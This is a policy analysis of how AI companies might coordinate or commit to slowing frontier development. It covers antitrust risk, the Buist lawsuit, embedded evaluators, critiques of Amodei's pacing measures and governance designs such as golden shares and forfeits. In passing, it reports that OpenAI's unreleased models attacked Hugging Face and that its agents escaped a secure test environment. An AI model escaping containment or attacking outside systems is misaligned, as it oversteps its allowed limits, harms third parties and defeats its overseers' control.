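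- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with each other. This is the most likely to be illegal per se.

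Written triggers, duties to notify, inspections and penalties would reassure Birch that Alder will keep its promise to pause, but they would also make the pause easier to prosecute, because they would prove to a judge that the two companies had an agreement.

Control of the votes is no help here, because customers and state attorneys general can sue without being shareholders.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

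Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are asking for a jury trial, an order against the agreement and three times the losses they can prove.

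Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost little. If the slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 50 million people for a year, the loss would be $600 million, and treble damages would be $1.8 billion.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and they treat Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

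The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their complaint is that the companies agreed on a slowdown among themselves.

The case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Three executives welcomed a fourth's essay, which is not obviously a contract, and companies with the same worries might slow down separately. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, though sharing research on how to test models would be very different from deciding together how fast to build them. Critics of the plan complain that nobody promised anything definite, and that may be the companies' best defence.

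No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Whatever the outcome, the suit gives companies a reason to prefer steps they can take alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies whether or not its rivals do anything similar, so it involves no agreement. But a company acting alone bears the whole cost, which helps explain why the wait is so short. OpenAI also acted alone in late September when, as Fortune reported, it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

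### Getting permission from the government

Lawyers disagree about how much permission the companies need. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked outside contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

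New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be the smallest change. The two agencies, which both enforce federal competition law, have opened an inquiry into how they should treat collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work. Felstead suggests they could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Guidance would not stop state attorneys general from bringing their own cases, nor would it stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

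Congress could also stop those lawsuits by passing an exemption, but the idea has powerful opponents. Senators had tried to add one for AI to a defence bill before the September dispute became public (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

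The two sides also describe the request differently. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and the government could grant it without taking part in them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Companies could use a narrow waiver to compare test results or warn each other about a dangerous behaviour, but not to agree on release dates.

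Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model passes specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey it would not be conspiring, so they would need no exemption. The law would also bind Meta and Microsoft, which never accepted the voluntary plan. In the Alder and Birch example, it would remove the choice to race, provided the government could detect and punish violations. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work the same way if Congress adopted it. Bills already before Congress offer other alternatives to voluntary promises.

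### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that companies have already begun to carry out. A company can bring in an evaluator without making an agreement with its competitors, so this step avoids the antitrust problem. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Evaluators need access during training to catch dangers like the one at OpenAI in July, when models it had not yet released attacked Hugging Face.

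In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

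These limits could matter a lot in a joint slowdown. Suppose METR finds that a company has broken a promised waiting period on the third day. A report published that week would let rivals respond before the company gained much, but one published three months later would reach them after they had fallen behind. Redactions raise a similar problem. A company has good reasons to hide its training methods, but a rival may need some of those details to judge whether the company has slowed down.

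A narrow scope can also keep an assessor from examining the most important question. An assessor invited to study how a finished model behaves might never see the records of a training run. Working with several assessors reduces this risk only if some cover what others leave out.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it an obvious candidate for the shared auditor in Felstead's second arrangement. For now, it only assesses and reports in these programmes. If the two companies let it trigger a pause at one after a failed test at the other, their commitment would be stronger, but it would also raise a bigger antitrust problem.

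An evaluator has no vote and can't stop a training run. The directors, trustees or founders who hold that power may act on an evaluator's report, either on their own or under public pressure. At SpaceX or Meta, nobody inside the company could overrule the founder if an evaluator found a broken promise, so the right to publish would matter even more there.

### Whether the plan serves the companies that proposed it

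Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was expected to tell investors that it could pursue $30 trillion of potential revenue.

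A joint slowdown benefits the leading company more than its competitors, because it makes the leader harder to overtake. Amodei wrote that coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no company would lose ground to its competitors, but a company in second place might want to overtake the leader.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They still offer a way to structure safety talks between rivals until Washington provides leadership. The Trump administration uses the phrase "moat-digging" to express a related suspicion, that big companies want rules to keep smaller ones out.

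The November essay contains some evidence that Anthropic wants more than protection for itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. Amodei could be sincere and still propose a plan that happens to suit Anthropic, so it makes more sense to judge the plan by what it would require Anthropic to give up.

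Investors did not seem to expect the waiting period and the pretraining delay to cost Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the two measures. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and Amodei's essay discussed many other subjects.

### How much time the speed limits would buy

Other critics accept Amodei's aims but think his measures are far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it stayed in force throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

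These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company might avoid much of the delay if the rule applied only to models that "advance the frontier" and the company decided which models qualified.

The six-week pretraining delay looks much weaker by this measure. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic may give up six weeks of its lead on a product and gain the public less than a week. How much a company gives up for a safety measure can therefore be a poor guide to how much good the measure does.

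The wait would slow research only to the extent that it forced researchers to rely on noticeably weaker tools, so a longer wait would do more. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a model held back for 14 days could handle tasks about 8% shorter than the newest model could. The gap would be about 29% after 60 days and 41% after 90.

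Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of models remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

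Lifland is more positive. He supports the risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and sees some value in Anthropic practising a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary. But he wants a real pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

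Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and American companies might be able to take that long without being overtaken. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a speed limit on every American developer would use up that lead before the research was finished, unless China accepted a limit too.

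## Other governance designs and how well each would hold a promise

Suppose Alder, the imaginary AI company from the pacing example, promises not to train any model beyond a stated level of capability until outside evaluators have passed its safeguards. Six months later, its rival Birch moves ahead before the evaluators have finished, and Alder's founder wants to resume training. The founder owns 10% of the company but holds 52.6% of the votes, because the founder's shares carry ten votes each. Resuming now would be worth $3 billion to Alder, and the founder would value catching up with Birch at another $200 million.

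If the promise is only a published policy, the founder can drop it the same day without anyone's consent. Alder would lose some goodwill, and outsiders might not find out for months. Other designs differ in whose consent the founder would need, how long it would take to get, what the company would lose by breaking the promise, and who would know.

### Equal votes, sunset clauses and employee votes

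Open MIC opposes unequal voting rights at AI developers and wants investors to act before those companies go public. The timing matters because shareholders can't undo a dual-class structure without the controller's consent, as Adams and Ferreira explain. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public with special voting rights, so OpenAI is the main developer whose future public investors can still bargain over voting rights.

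With one vote per share, Alder's founder would have 10% of the votes and could not replace a board that wanted to wait. But the board could end the halt in an afternoon, and the other shareholders would receive $2.7 billion of the $3 billion gain. Adams and Ferreira cite Libson and Hannes (2025), who argue that pressure from large investors has led established companies to drop many of their takeover defences. Activist hedge funds that contest board seats are now the main threat to incumbents, and one could campaign against directors who kept the halt in place.

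Equal votes would make it harder for the founder to break Alder's promise but easier for investors to do so. Supporters of equal votes could argue that investors with diversified holdings have a reason to keep the promise, because they would lose from a serious AI accident. The votes at Meta and Alphabet give this argument little support, since outside shareholders strongly backed equal voting but mostly rejected the proposals on AI oversight.

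A sunset clause makes the same change later, by ending the founder's special votes on a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors has long asked for special votes to end within seven years of a listing, and the sponsors of the equal-voting proposal at Meta suggested a similar period. Under a seven-year clause, if Alder listed two years ago, its founder could still break the promise alone for another five years. Founders object that a fixed date could remove them halfway through a long project. A clause can address this by letting the other shareholders vote for an extension. A founder whose votes were about to expire might also rush a risky model to completion.

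A sunset clause can also depend on an event, such as the founder's death or a fall in their stake. A clause tied to the stake limits the control gap. Under Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, a founder with a private benefit of $200 million will accept a loss to the company of up to $2 billion with a 10% stake and $4 billion with a 5% stake. If the special votes ended whenever the stake fell below 10%, this founder would have no reason to accept a loss above $2 billion while in control. That would restrain a reckless founder, but it would also limit how much a cautious one would sacrifice.

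Employee votes would give a say to people who know the models well. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that never became law, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors at very large companies. That wouldn't protect Alder's promise, because the founder could still choose the other 60%. A charter rule requiring a majority of employees to approve the restart would be stronger. A ballot might take a week or two, and thousands of people would know about it.

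Employees might vote to resume, though. Most of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the signers also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. But they signed in public, and many had money at stake. A secret ballot with one vote per person rather than per share might produce a different result, especially if staff could read the evaluators' findings first.

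### A veto over one decision

Fan and Nguyen want company law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. A founder could not abolish the committee, but could replace its members unless the law also protected their seats. At Alder, where the founder can act by written consent, replacing them might delay the restart by a day. Supporters could answer that dismissing a safety committee would at least alert the public.

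A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, regardless of who holds the other votes. The American government holds one in U.S. Steel. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* explains that the Trump administration acquired it while approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel of Japan. The share has no claim on profits, but it lets the president veto decisions including moving the headquarters and closing some plants early. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

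In that case the government used its influence to keep a plant running. A golden share at an AI company would therefore have to give its holder a veto over starting or resuming work, but not over stopping it. Alder's charter could forbid training above the stated level without the holder's written consent. The founder could not remove the rule with a 52.6% majority, because Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm that class's special rights.

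Governments have drawbacks as holders of a golden share. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably leads to "stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". But R Street uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake. A veto without any claim on profits would give officials less reason to favour the company over its competitors.

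Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger government role in a bill that would transfer half the equity of the leading AI companies to the federal government, along with votes and board seats. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, opposes the idea but concedes that it appeals even to some conservatives, according to Fortune (2026). If the government held half of Alder's shares, it would receive $1.5 billion of the gain from resuming. OpenAI has also suggested giving the government a stake, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release would then have a financial interest in the decision.

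A trust could hold the veto instead. Since 2018, the Purpose Foundation, which promotes this kind of ownership, has held a share in the search engine Ecosia that lets it veto a sale of the company. Anthropic's trust has broader but less direct power, because it elects directors but cannot veto a training run.

Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians with no money at stake also applies to a veto-holder. But a trustee who could block only one kind of training run would have fewer ways to harm investors than a board like Ben & Jerry's, which could act on anything from products to marketing. The founder might try to move the model to another company they own, as Unilever transferred the rights to sell ice cream in Israel, so the charter would have to bar Alder from transferring models or computing power to such a company without the veto-holder's consent.

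Alder could also sign a contract with an evaluator that forbids Alder to resume without the evaluator's approval. If the evaluator owned shares, section 122(18) would let the contract restrain the board directly. But if Alder broke the contract, courts would usually award the evaluator the money it had lost, and an evaluator loses very little when a company trains a model too early. A judge might order Alder to stop, but the evaluator could not count on that and would have to learn of the breach in time to ask.

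### Forfeits, pay and commercial contracts

Thomas Schelling described a way to give such a contract force in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a house buyer wants to convince the seller that they won't pay more than $16,000, so they make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more. Alder could similarly agree to forfeit money to a third party if it resumed before the checks were complete.

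Resuming would be worth $500 million to the founder, made up of $300 million from their 10% share of Alder's gain and $200 million in private benefit. Because the founder bears only a tenth of any penalty on the company, Alder would have to forfeit more than $5 billion to deter them. If the founder paid the penalty personally, just over $500 million would be enough. With a 5% stake, the company's forfeit would have to exceed $7 billion, and a personal one $350 million. If a breach had only a 50% chance of being detected, each sum would have to double.

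Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that greatly exceeds the other side's likely loss. The founder might reduce this problem by putting shares in an independent trust at the start, which would return them only after the evaluators approved the safeguards. A more serious problem is that nobody else knows how much the founder values winning. If catching up with Birch were worth $10 billion to the founder, they would willingly give up $500 million to do it.

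A founder who cares that much about winning probably also cares about control, so votes may be a better forfeit than money. Under Meta's 2026 plan for Class C shares, some of Mark Zuckerberg's special shares would become ordinary ones if he broke the plan's rules on selling stock. The plan is on hold while shareholders challenge it in court. If a breach converted a fifth of the Alder founder's special shares, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 52.6% to 47.7%, which would end their majority but probably not their control. About 61% of the special shares would have to convert to bring the founder below a third of the votes. The evaluators would need to certify the breach, because directors whom the founder can remove might never find one.

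Making pay depend on keeping a safety commitment suits hired executives better than founders. Suppose Alder were widely held and its chief executive owned 0.1% of the stock. Resuming would add $3 million to the value of the executive's shares, so a $20 million bonus for waiting could outweigh the gain. The same bonus would hardly matter to the founder. The sponsors of Meta's child-safety proposal wanted the company to consider such pay conditions, though few outside shareholders agreed.

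Performance shares can be large enough to matter even to a founder, and a company could attach a safety condition to an award as large as Elon Musk's for building data centres in space. Critics of pay targets would expect executives to negotiate easy targets. Having outside evaluators decide whether the company has met the condition would help, but a controlling founder could still persuade the board to replace a lost award with a new one.

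Lenders and customers could hold Alder to its promise through ordinary commercial contracts. In 2017 banks led by ING lent Philips, the Dutch health technology company, €1 billion at an interest rate that depended partly on its sustainability rating. Such adjustments are usually small. On a $20 billion loan, an extra 0.1 percentage points would cost Alder $20 million a year, which the founder would barely notice. A right to demand immediate repayment would be a much greater threat.

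Lenders would have little reason to use that right, because a company that falls behind its rivals is less likely to repay its debts. Customers may also prefer to get a better model sooner. Alder could make a waiver harder to arrange by giving each of its thousand largest customers a separate right to a refund. The founder would then have to persuade all of them or pay those who refused. A bank or hospital that worries about a dangerous model in its own systems might well refuse.

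### Licensing and limits set by law

Many safety advocates think companies should not make this decision. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By June 2026 it had proposed a federal framework that would write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)).

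Three bills would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. None had become law as of 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | Effect on Alder's restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Regulators could forbid it by limiting growth in capabilities |
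| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Alder would need approval to release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Representative Lori Trahan's bill, without its original Republican co-leader | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

Requiring a licence to release a model would not protect Alder's promise, because the founder wants to train a model beyond the limit. The company could do so, use the model in its own research and apply for approval later. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to matching the promise. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources companies use to develop models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim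 and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Under that bill, the founder would need CAISI to loosen the limit. Government evaluators would probably notice a breach, and Alder could face civil penalties. One of the bill's sponsors said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their safety would still depend on officials, and a president who wanted faster development could appoint people who would relax the limit.

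The SAFE AI Act would also come too late for a promise that Alder made today. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

Congress has not moved quickly so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The original FRONTIER Act did go from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, and six representatives from both parties sponsored it (*Congress moves at tech pace*). But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these that have not passed by early January 2027.

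The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could tell the public that Alder had resumed training, but would not have the power to refuse consent.

### The case against a legal limit

If Birch were a Chinese company, an American law would restrain Alder but not Birch. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. This would reduce Alder's disadvantage, but a Chinese company that was already ahead would depend less on American work.

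Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and that halting progress only to resume it later in a worse position would be a blunder. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a definition that inspectors could check. A cap would limit the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and independent auditors would verify the companies' reports of how they use it. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while customers and safety research get more computing power. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

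Alder's promise might be easier to enforce in this form. Auditors can measure how much computing power a company uses, but people can argue indefinitely about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgements about risk, but still thinks the government should be able to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

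Government power can be arbitrary. The Commerce Department, for example, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but criticises officials for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. It sees this as a reason to pass a law. Without one, Alder could face a sudden order with no clear way to appeal.

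Companies also try to influence the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies". Six weeks later, Dario Amodei publicly asked for the government to have the power to block training as well as releases, which is closer to what Alder's promise needs.

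### How the designs compare

| Design | Whose consent the founder needs | Earliest restart | Cost of a breach | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Nobody's | Same day | Goodwill | Insiders |
| One share, one vote | The board's | Same day, if the board agrees | Goodwill | The board |
| Seven-year sunset | Nobody's until it takes effect, then the board's | Same day | Goodwill | Insiders |
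| Employee ballot | Most employees' | A week or two | A lawsuit, if the rule is in the charter | Thousands of employees |
| Board safety committee | The committee's, unless the founder replaces it | About a day | Goodwill, perhaps legal penalties | The board |
| Golden share | The holder's | When the holder agrees | A lawsuit and probably a court order | The holder, if it can inspect |
| Contract with an evaluator | The evaluator's | When the evaluator agrees | Uncertain damages | The evaluator |
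| Forfeit | Nobody's | Same day | Money or votes | Whoever certifies the breach |
| Pay condition | Nobody's | Same day | A bonus or share award | The board and any evaluator |
| Customer or loan contract | Nobody's | Same day | Refunds or early repayment | Customers or lenders, once informed |
| SAFE AI Act limit | Federal officials' | When officials relax the limit | Civil penalties | Government evaluators |

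A golden share held by a trust looks like the strongest design that Alder could adopt without waiting for Congress. The trust would need regular reports from an embedded evaluator, since otherwise the founder could restart training in secret. A personal forfeit would help by making a secret restart expensive for the founder. The founder would have to agree to both while still willing to wait, because they would have strong reasons to refuse once Birch moved ahead.

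### When the promise itself is a mistake

A rule that the founder can't easily break may also be hard to correct. The stated capability might turn out to be harmless, the evaluators might run out of money, or Birch might be so careless that the public would be safer with Alder in the lead. Adams and Ferreira's point about protecting mistaken founders applies here, so there has to be a way to replace a bad rule.

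The right amount of flexibility depends on how often resuming would be a mistake. Suppose a mistaken restart would do $100 billion of damage to the public, and waiting unnecessarily would cost Alder $3 billion. Let q be the chance that resuming would be a mistake. If the founder always resumes, the expected loss in billions is 100q. If an unbreakable rule always makes Alder wait, the expected loss is 3(1 − q). A veto-holder who judges correctly 80% of the time would have an expected loss of

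0.2 × 100q + 0.2 × 3(1 − q)

With these numbers, the founder's free choice is best only when q is below about 0.7%, the veto-holder is best between 0.7% and about 10.7%, and the unbreakable rule is best above that. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, the unbreakable rule would be best above about 1.2%. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe therefore have a reason to prefer rigid rules, while those who expect smaller accidents should want someone who can grant exceptions.

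Alder could also make its promise easier to tighten than to loosen. The board could lower the capability limit by itself, but could raise it only with the trust's consent and after a 30-day public notice. The trust could replace a faulty test with a better one without dropping the requirement to pass a test. Amodei's proposed waiting period is similar in that a government agency could lengthen it.

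An expiry date would also limit the damage from a bad rule, but it gives the founder a new chance to escape a good one. If Alder's promise lapsed after a year unless the founder renewed it, the founder could wait for the date. If the promise instead continued unless the trust ended it, the founder would have to persuade the trust that it was no longer useful.
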